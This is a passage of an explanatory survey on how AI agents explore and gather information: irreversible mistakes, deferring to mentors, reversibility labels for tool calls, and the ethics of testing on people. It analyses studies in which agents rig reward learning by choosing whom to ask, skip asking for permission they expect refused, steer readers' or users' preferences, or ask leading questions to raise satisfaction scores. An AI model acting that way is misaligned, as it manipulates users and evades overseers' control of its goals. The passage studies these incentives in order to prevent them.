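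But if the assistant adopts the new option, the distress continues for everyone who receives it. The new option's advantage is at most 0.2 successes per person, so distress equivalent to 0.2 lost successes per person cancels that advantage at any horizon. If the harm is greater, adoption is a mistake, and the total loss grows with the number of users. A large horizon therefore makes the losses during a test look small, but the assistant can still adopt a harmful option if the test measures the wrong thing.

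The missing harm can be added to the utility function if someone has anticipated it and the system can measure it. Bastani and colleagues describe a company that shows a customer an inappropriate advertisement and loses that customer for good. A system that records only clicks would count this as one missed click. Some unanticipated harms will show up in a pilot test if people can report them in their own words, but others appear only after the test has ended, and some are permanent.

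### Many copies of one system

The horizon argument also assumes that the results of one test are used for everybody. Suppose 1,000 copies of an assistant work for separate clients, and each is expected to serve 1,000 people after a test. A 100-person test looks worthwhile for each copy because it would gain 60 successes and lose 8. If every copy runs the test, 100,000 people take part and the expected loss is 8,000 successes, whereas a single shared test would lose only 8. Copies with the same flawed estimates are also likely to choose the same bad experiment.

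Sharing results prevents duplication but can lead to too little exploration, because each client would rather have someone else's users take the risk. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of users who each make several decisions in a row, see all earlier results and explore only as much as benefits themselves. Even with their combined exploration, there is always some chance in this model that users will abandon the better option for good, however many decisions each one makes. The paper concludes that someone outside the group must still arrange for exploration.

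That exploration need not involve everyone. In the 2023 model by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, a small fraction of users who are optimistic about untried options can greatly reduce the group's regret, as long as everyone sees their results. A developer could ask for volunteers and share what they learn with every copy of the system. But in the model, all users respond alike, so the results might not carry over if volunteers differ from everyone else.

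## Can an agent explore safely when some mistakes are permanent?

The bandit methods described so far assume the same options remain available after every mistake. If an assistant gives one person the worse option, it can still serve the next person as well as before. But if it sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, nothing it does later will make the diagnosis private again. An act is irreversible if some earlier state or option cannot be restored afterward.

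A longer horizon increases the size of a permanent loss just as it increases the value of information, so it gives no reason to accept a greater risk of such a loss. In the running example, a 1 in 11 chance of losing both options was enough to cancel the benefit of perfect information, and that limit stays the same however many later people there are. If each of the 100 trials carries an independent risk of destroying both options, that risk must stay below about 1 in 1,050 to keep the total risk under the limit.

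### Why guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable

Researchers usually model an agent's environment as a set of states and actions that move the agent between them. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, given a suitable policy. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that in such an environment, an agent that gives every action some probability will eventually visit every state. It can learn by trying everything, because it can always return from a bad state.

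Without that assumption, learning can fail at the first step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will choose wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible arrangements. If the rewards are 1 and 0, its expected regret over T steps in that arrangement is at least about T/2, and later learning cannot reduce it.

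Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes, or that someone periodically returns it to its starting state. Others measure the agent against the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell, where nothing it does makes any difference, has no further regret.

### An agent that must try everything

Even that lenient standard can be dangerous to meet, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of its policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, in which distant rewards eventually count for very little. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate,

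V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

Here hₜ is everything that happened before step t, V is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from there.

The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, under which no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value that approaches 1. A value near 1 would mean nearly perfect rewards from then on. Perfect rewards can still occur, even infinitely often, as long as they don't fill almost all of the future the agent cares about.

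Suppose the agent keeps returning to a room with an unmarked switch but presses the switch only ten times. Consider a second environment that is identical except that an eleventh press brings perfect rewards forever. A program could describe this environment too, so the guarantee must also hold there. The agent has made the same observations in both environments, so it cannot tell them apart. In the second, the best available value is 1 every time the agent enters the room, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. The agent therefore never becomes optimal, which contradicts the guarantee, so it must press the switch an eleventh time. The same argument requires a twelfth press, and so on without end. It also applies to any longer sequence of actions that a program could specify.

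If each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 1% by 5,000 presses and approaches zero as n grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if recognizable opportunities to cause it stop arising. In general, any event, such as the release of every user's medical records, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act.

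Real agents don't need such a guarantee, and an agent without one can stop exploring. The theorem also gives no date by which anything must happen. Its proof depends on the agent taking every possible world seriously, including those in which one more press brings paradise. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so gave up any guarantee of finding the best possible way to live.

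Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. For an agent that discounts rewards by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes about 99% confident that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss a large reward, as the greedy agents of the previous section did, but stopping is reasonable if further attempts could be fatal.

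However, an agent that maximizes expected reward in this way is careful only if its starting credences give it reason to be. If those credences make a deadly switch look harmless, the agent may press it and be destroyed. The theorem rules out one ambitious guarantee about exploration, but giving up that guarantee does not make an agent safe.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best to it or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers rises with the information it expects to gain by watching the mentor for a while. It measures this gain by how far its credences about the environment and the mentor's policy are likely to move:

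information gain = Σ new credence × log(new credence / old credence)

The sum covers every hypothesis the agent considers. In the running example, giving the new option to one person yields an expected 0.10 bits of information. The assistant can never expect to gain more than 0.88 bits in total, because that is all the uncertainty it has.

Mentee's two guarantees depend on its having only a finite amount to learn. First, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, because deferring at some minimum rate forever would give it an infinite amount of information. Second, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once it has nothing left to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if its own did worse.

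Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares dispensed rewards, and about a fifth held traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps. A mentor can therefore help even if it has no skill at the task, provided it avoids the relevant danger. However, this mentor knew about every trap, whereas a doctor doesn't know all the dangers of an untested drug.

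A mentor can avoid a danger without being able to explain or even recognize it. A pilot may never perform a fatal sequence of maneuvers simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer having the agent defer to a mentor over letting a human veto its proposals, unless the human can reliably spot risky actions as they arise. But the mentor's caution protects Mentee only while the mentor is choosing. When Mentee follows its own judgment, it can still generalize badly and make a fatal mistake. The second guarantee also compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee would hold even after such a mistake.

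Plaut and colleagues correct this last weakness by comparing the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. Their agent asks for help when it hasn't seen the mentor take the action it is considering in a similar enough situation. They prove that both its regret relative to the mentor and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, even though some mistakes are permanent. Their main assumption is that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

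That assumption requires a reliable way to recognize similarity. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost alike, but the agent must treat them as different if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm. Both bounds also grow steeply, roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) if n numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps could require about 32,000 requests for help when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of requests.

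### Limits on losses and side effects

In one approach that Cohen and colleagues describe, an agent without a mentor considers a range of plausible models of the environment and picks the action whose worst expected result is best. In the running example, the new option might succeed for only 40% of people, so the assistant would always recommend the known one, even if it were 90% confident that the new option's success rate was 80%. This rule is safe against every danger in the agent's models, but it can prevent the agent from ever learning that a danger is absent.

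A less strict rule lets the agent explore on a budget. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Their rule requires the total expected reward after every step to be at least a share 1 − α of what the default option would have earned:

μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

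Here μ₀ is the default option's expected reward and α is the share of that reward the company is willing to lose. With α = 0.1 and a known option that succeeds for 60% of people, each person who gets the known option adds 0.06 to the budget. If the assistant knows nothing about the new option, it must allow for a success rate of zero, so the first trial requires a budget of 0.54. It can run that trial after serving nine people with the known option. If it were sure that the new option succeeds for at least 40% of people, three would be enough.

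Wu and colleagues combined this rule with an upper confidence bound method. Obeying the rule adds a fixed amount to the usual limit on regret, while saving up the whole budget before exploring multiplies that limit. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to agents whose actions change their later situation. It finds that no learner can guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall below the baseline's, so the rule has to use expected rewards.

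The rule handles irreversible harm poorly because it adds everyone's results together. A permanent injury to one person counts as one missed success, so good results for nine others can offset it. The budget also does not protect the default option itself. If a trial can make that option unavailable, serving more people with it beforehand will not bring it back.

Side-effect penalties address permanent change more directly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes reducing an agent's reward when it makes states harder to reach. A strict ban on irreversible acts would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette if the reward is large enough, but it will walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few steps.

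The penalty needs a baseline for comparison, and obvious choices can lead to strange behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In one simulated restaurant, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the effects of each action, including delayed ones, with the effects of doing nothing at that step.

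Their penalty averages the loss of reachability over all states, so it is larger for breaking two vases than for breaking one. Two vases have four combinations of broken and intact. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, and breaking both puts out three-quarters. But each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so the hundredth would add almost nothing unless the designer gave some states more weight. A later method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method, adjusting the penalty's strength during use to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

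Agents built on language models do not reliably avoid such side effects on their own. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave two models a grid puzzle where the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, from which it could not be recovered. Without warnings, both models usually took that route. When they received a 1-bit danger signal after each unsafe step, they usually learned the detour within one or two rounds of practice. But they learned it by pushing the box and then restarting with a fresh grid, which is impossible when the first mistake is permanent.

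### Labeling what an agent can undo

An agent can use labels that people prepare in advance instead of learning for itself which acts are permanent. Language-model agents act mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "delete this file" or "send this email". Many tools connect to AI systems through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It lets developers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 such tools and found that only 12.9% had a usable label for whether they were destructive. MCP also has no standard field for describing how to reverse or offset a call's effects.

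Several projects in 2026 tried to provide better labels. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built POLAR, which looks for a way to undo each proposed change before the agent makes it. POLAR scores the undo sequence by its weakest step and blocks the change if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, it raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It often lowered the scores of stronger models, and the two strongest lost more than 0.2 points out of 1 on the shop's tasks. The task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

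The most detailed scheme is in *Can You Undo It?* by Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026), which has five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action compensates at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
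| R4 | Nothing can reverse or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They could compare 481 of these labels with ones derived from the developers' own markings, and 118 differed. Their labels are drafts, however. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more cautious.

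Their experiments also show that an undo command is weak evidence that an action can be reversed. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased work someone else had added afterwards. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. The same tool call can therefore need different reversibility labels, depending on the software and on what other people have done since.

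### What the labels miss

Most of these schemes check for changes to stored data. Zhai and colleagues class reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page as actions that never need undoing, and POLAR does not check such actions. But a query can give information to whoever receives it. If a health assistant searches an outside company's database for a named patient and a rare disease, the search doesn't change the database, but the company's staff can now see that someone suspects the patient has the disease. Creating a private draft, by contrast, changes stored data but is easy to reverse.

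How a scheme classifies a sent email depends on what it counts as an effect. Zhai and colleagues hold that the agent can compensate for a sent email by sending a correction. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, class sending one as destructive because it reaches other people, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. The second view fits questions better. If an assistant asks an employer whether a worker has mentioned being ill, a follow-up saying "please ignore this" does not remove the employer's suspicion that the worker is ill, and may strengthen it.

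Waghmare and Sufi go further than the others by putting any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. They label an ordinary web fetch R0, but add a rule that once an agent has read data, any later call that could carry data to an unapproved destination counts as R4. They applied this rule to records of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have stopped the agent to ask for approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that mainly flagged changes to data. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, requests for approval rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. These results come from one model's past runs, and nobody tested how people would have answered the requests.

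This scheme still has gaps. It classifies an edit to a shared document only by whether the agent can undo it, even if the edit automatically notifies the document's readers. A read can also remove an option without informing anyone, as in Zhang's artificial worlds. Zhai and colleagues assume that an agent can always discard what it has learned by deleting the latest part of its working text, but that would not restore the lost option or change what other people have learned from the agent's questions.

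Reversibility labels for information-gathering acts should therefore cover what people will know afterwards and which options will remain, as well as what happens to stored data. They also need to be separate from judgments of harm. Neither a request for a mentor's help nor a leaked diagnosis can be taken back, so an agent that avoided every irreversible act could never ask for help.

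## What if an agent's questions change the answers?

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge toward the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a simulated self-driving car this ability. The car chose movements that would provoke a revealing reaction, whereas most earlier systems just watched people and updated their estimates.

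The car starts with a credence that the other driver is attentive rather than distracted. It predicts how each kind of driver would respond to each movement it could make, assuming that drivers usually do what best serves their own goals. It then looks for the movements with the highest expected score, where the score is

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × r

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and bₜ and bₜ₊₁ are the car's credences before and after the driver reacts. The term r is the ordinary reward for driving well, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that reward counts.

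Suppose the car's credence that the other driver is attentive is 0.5. While the car stays in its lane, attentive drivers slow down 55% of the time and distracted drivers 45% of the time, so observing one reaction yields less than 0.01 bits of information. If the car nudges toward the other lane, the figures become 90% and 10%, and one reaction yields 0.53 bits. The nudge is informative only because it makes attentive drivers slow down.

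Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on eight people in a driving simulator, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. These probes identified the driver's state more accurately than passive observation. The car also backed off when the driver seemed distracted. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, but on a real road the distracted drivers the probe is meant to detect are also the least able to avoid the car.

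The method assumes that the driver's state stays the same throughout. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, and that they had not tested whether people would accept it. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) still assumed a static driver and left relaxing that assumption to future work. Newer cars can also talk, and Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a vehicle that clarifies requests and explains its maneuvers helps shape the behavior it observes.

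### Asking a parent which goal to pursue

The car has its own goal and probes drivers only to pursue it better. An agent that asks people what its goal should be has a further reason to influence the answer, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyze this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever that parent says. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor only 1, because it is easier to do well in banking.

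Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other thinks | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
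| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule assigns a goal, or a probability for each goal, to every possible world, and the agent only has to find out which world it is in. In symbols:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a goal, h is the complete record of what the agent did and observed, and μ is a possible world. The agent's actions affect what it learns about the world, but they do not appear in P(R | μ), the rule that connects worlds to goals. If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact by asking either one.

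A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the conclusion it expects to reach. In simplified form, the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) × P(R | h)

must be the same for every policy π. This extends the condition that Skyrms placed on learning, that current credences equal the average of expected future ones, to every course of action the agent could take. Every uninfluenceable process meets it.

When the parents' answers are independent, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But the answers don't reflect a fixed rule that assigns one career to each possible world. Suppose the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain of banking, and asking the father would make the child certain of medicine, so the rule would have to assign both careers to the same world. The child's choice of parent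 determines the career, although the child cannot tell in advance which career a choice will lead to.

In the riggable case, the child knows what each parent will answer and can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child learns nothing from the conversation, even though it looks like a request for advice.

### Reversed goals and certain losses

An unriggable process can still give an agent the wrong goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent has good reason to reverse its goal. If it does, it ends up with the wrong goal every time, but the overall frequency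 of each goal doesn't reveal the problem.

A riggable process can also make an agent accept a loss that is certain under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. If banking is the right goal, asking her gives 9 points and asking the father gives 10. If medicine is right, asking her gives 0 and asking him gives 1. Asking the father is better either way. But the child compares the 9 points it would get as a banker after asking the mother with the 1 point it would get as a doctor after asking the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. They also prove that for any riggable process, the goals can be reassigned so that the best policy does accept one. A riggable learner that avoids such losses therefore does so only because of the goals it happens to have.

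In a small simulated world, riggable agents asked pointless questions and avoided useful ones. An agent that already knew the mother would answer "banker" still went to ask her before collecting its money, because only her answer would make banking its official goal. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent asked neither. Without an answer, it gave each career half weight, so it could take the banker's money and credit itself with 4.9 points, although its true score was −0.1. An assistant that expects a user to refuse permission has a similar reason not to ask.

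### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the goal to an answer the agent cannot affect. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the agent never been turned on, writing the note achieves nothing. The agent can still search for evidence of what the person would have written.

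This remedy works for any learning process, but it requires a default course of action to define "would have". In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. The remedy stops the agent from choosing between the parents, but it does not show which parent is right. Designers must also specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They must settle most of this in advance, since Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because people often notice what they left out only after they see an agent at work.

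### Learning about people or steering them

An agent that isn't trying to learn its goal from people can also benefit from changing them. Suppose a news service rewards a recommender for predicting what its readers will click. The recommender can get better at predicting, or it can make the readers more predictable. It might do the latter by changing readers' interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

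"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learner can detect. In one of its tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts slightly more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the program's squared error and can save more later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Programs often did when the researchers trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Selection favored copies whose earlier predictions had made later ones easier, although the formula for scoring each prediction stayed the same.

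A simulated news service gave similar results. Its designers assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in the topic, and that readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Selection among copies made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that the problem grows with ability. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between environments so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

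The field of performative prediction studies how predictions influence what they predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here θ is the new model, φ is the current one, and D(θ) and D(φ) are the data people produce when each is in use. Learning means reducing Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's error on people as they behave now. Steering means reducing the term in brackets, which is the change in that error once people respond to the new model.

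Accurate predictions do not show which of the two has happened. Suppose 20% of a support service's users would choose a chatbot over a human counselor on their own. The service displays a prediction of this share, and each percentage point it displays persuades another 0.6% of users to choose the chatbot. If it displays 20%, the true share becomes 32%. Updating the display to 32% raises the share to about 39%, and further updates settle at 50%, where the prediction is right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data no longer give reason to doubt the model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions influence people, but finds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

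Talking to a chatbot can change whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants which they would rather discuss an emotional experience with, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had wanted one. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Some people may have learned that the AI was better than they expected, although those in the first study who had asked for a human did not rate the AI's support as better than human support. If a company treated growing demand for AI support as evidence of what its users had always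 wanted, it would partly be measuring its own effect on them.

### Which preferences should count?

If an AI system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide which of that person's preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him at first scores −100, and each further showing once he believes them scores 100. If a system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to get him to believe the theories.

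Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as a skeptic. If he starts out believing, the system will keep him a believer, even if he later begins to change his mind. Using his final preferences gives the system a reason to convert him immediately.

A long horizon therefore increases what a system can gain by changing people, as well as the value of information about them. Shortening the horizon does not reliably prevent a system from influencing people, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses readers' trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

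Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. A tutor might face the same problem if a student's present self would rather not study.

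### If every question has some influence

One could argue that influence cannot be the objection to an agent's questions, because all questions influence people. Many systems, however, assume that the answers exist before the agent asks. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask questions that help reconstruct a user's "true" profile, and Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, uses simulated investors to test a method for choosing efficient questions. Such tests can show how quickly questions uncover a preference, but not whether they would change a real person's preference.

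People often form preferences during the conversation. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after explanations. Saracay and colleagues conclude that agents should help users form preferences. This seems right for a buyer who has never heard of a fabric, but the study does not show whether different examples would have led to different preferences.

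So an agent that never influenced anyone would often be useless. But not all influence is equally acceptable, because an agent may choose a question either to learn something or to produce a particular answer. Suppose a health assistant asks users whether they want automated reminders or calls from a nurse. It satisfies 90% of those who choose reminders but only 60% of those who choose calls. With a neutral question, half choose each, and 75% are satisfied overall. If the assistant first says that most people find reminders easier, 80% choose them, and satisfaction rises to 84%. An assistant rewarded for satisfaction therefore has an incentive to ask the leading question, even though the answers tell it less about what users wanted beforehand.

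Armstrong and colleagues' remedy gives a way to test whether an assistant has an incentive to shift users' answers. It scores the assistant by what users would have chosen after the neutral question and counts any other service as a failure. The leading question then satisfies only 57% of users, so the assistant has no reason to prefer it. If a designer had written the same remark by accident and the assistant had no other wording available, the influence would be incidental. The remark would affect users just as much, but the designer could fix the problem by deleting it. An assistant with an incentive to shift the answers would look for another way to do so.

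Under Carroll and colleagues' formal definition, a system has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences differ from how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This applies even when a question is optimal only because it is informative but happens to change the person's mind. The neutral-question test is narrower, but it needs an earlier answer as a baseline. Someone who has no preference until an agent explains the options has no such answer, so designers have to decide what a fair explanation would be.

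Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing an agent's incentive to change people over rewarding it for keeping them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. An agent rewarded for preserving a user's opinions would have a reason to withhold such arguments and evidence.

Questions that influence people only incidentally still need attention. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before answering. Those participants averaged 55 seconds reviewing each answer, versus 81 for the others, and accepted more answers unchanged (60% versus 46%). They also accepted more answers that broke one of their stated requirements (52% versus 39%). Being asked may not be the whole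 cause, because the questions also let the assistant tailor its answers to participants' preferences.

Nobody wrote those questions to make people less careful, but a developer could still select for that effect. If the developer compares several assistants and keeps the one whose answers users accept most often, that choice would favor assistants that ask such questions, partly because users then miss more of the assistants' mistakes.

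## Does uncertainty justify trying something on people?

An agent cannot learn everything by asking. For example, someone has to take a new treatment before anyone can find out whether it works. Patients expect to get the treatment their doctor thinks is best for them, but a randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, and often neither doctor nor patient knows which one the patient is getting.

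The law professor Charles Fried brought the word "equipoise" into research ethics with his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. He started from the premise that a doctor owes each patient "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health" (quoted in London 2020, *Equipoise*). A doctor may therefore choose between treatments at random only when uncertain which is better for that patient. Fried compared treatments by their expected benefit, so if two drugs each help 75% of patients but one helps them more, the doctor has to prescribe that one.

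By this standard, the assistant in the running example is not allowed to test the new option on anyone, because it expects that option to succeed for 52% of people and the known option for 60%.

### Why exact balance is too fragile

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) used the term "theoretical equipoise" to mean exactly balanced evidence for two treatments. He argued that requiring this balance would prevent almost all trials from starting or finishing.

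In the running example, the two options are balanced only if the assistant's credence in the higher success rate is exactly 0.5. If it starts there, one success raises the new option's expected success rate from 60% to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 50%. Either result ends the balance, so the test has to stop after one person. Freedman pointed out that the last pair of patients in a trial adds no more evidence than the first, so researchers should worry about this as much at the beginning as they tend to near the end, when the results are close to statistical significance.

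Theoretical equipoise also depends on accidents, such as a doctor's hunch or the scale of a graph. Freedman argued that hiding the interim results from the doctors does not help. He compared a doctor who agrees not to see them to one who fails to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

London adds that the rule permits unnecessary trials. If good evidence shows that two treatments are equally effective, theoretical equipoise holds and a trial comparing them can run to the end, but it will only confirm what doctors already know.

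### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, places the uncertainty in the expert community. Every expert may have a firm opinion, but if their opinions conflict, the profession does not know which treatment is better. He required that when a trial starts, experts disagree about which treatment is preferable, or be about to disagree because a new treatment has appeared. The design must also make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle the disagreement. Doctors who prefer one treatment can take part as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other.

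He defended this by arguing that good medicine rests on evidence that has convinced the profession. Doctors earn their licenses by learning that evidence, and ignoring a private hunch is not malpractice. Chance also largely determines whether a patient sees a doctor who prefers one treatment or an equally competent doctor who prefers the other. London argues that forbidding the trial would protect nobody, because patients would still get one treatment or the other depending on where they live or who is on call, and nobody would find out which works better.

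Clinical equipoise rules out some trials. Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, had no support among experts, so Freedman thought a trial of it would be unethical despite political pressure to hold one. A trial too artificial to guide ordinary practice fails the second condition.

In the running example, the assistant's credence of 0.3 isn't enough to determine whether clinical equipoise holds. If ten experts all share that credence, they all prefer the known option, and the test is unacceptable. But if seven have a credence of 0.15 and three have 0.65, the average is still 0.3, and the three expect the new option to succeed for 66% of people, so the first condition could then be satisfied.

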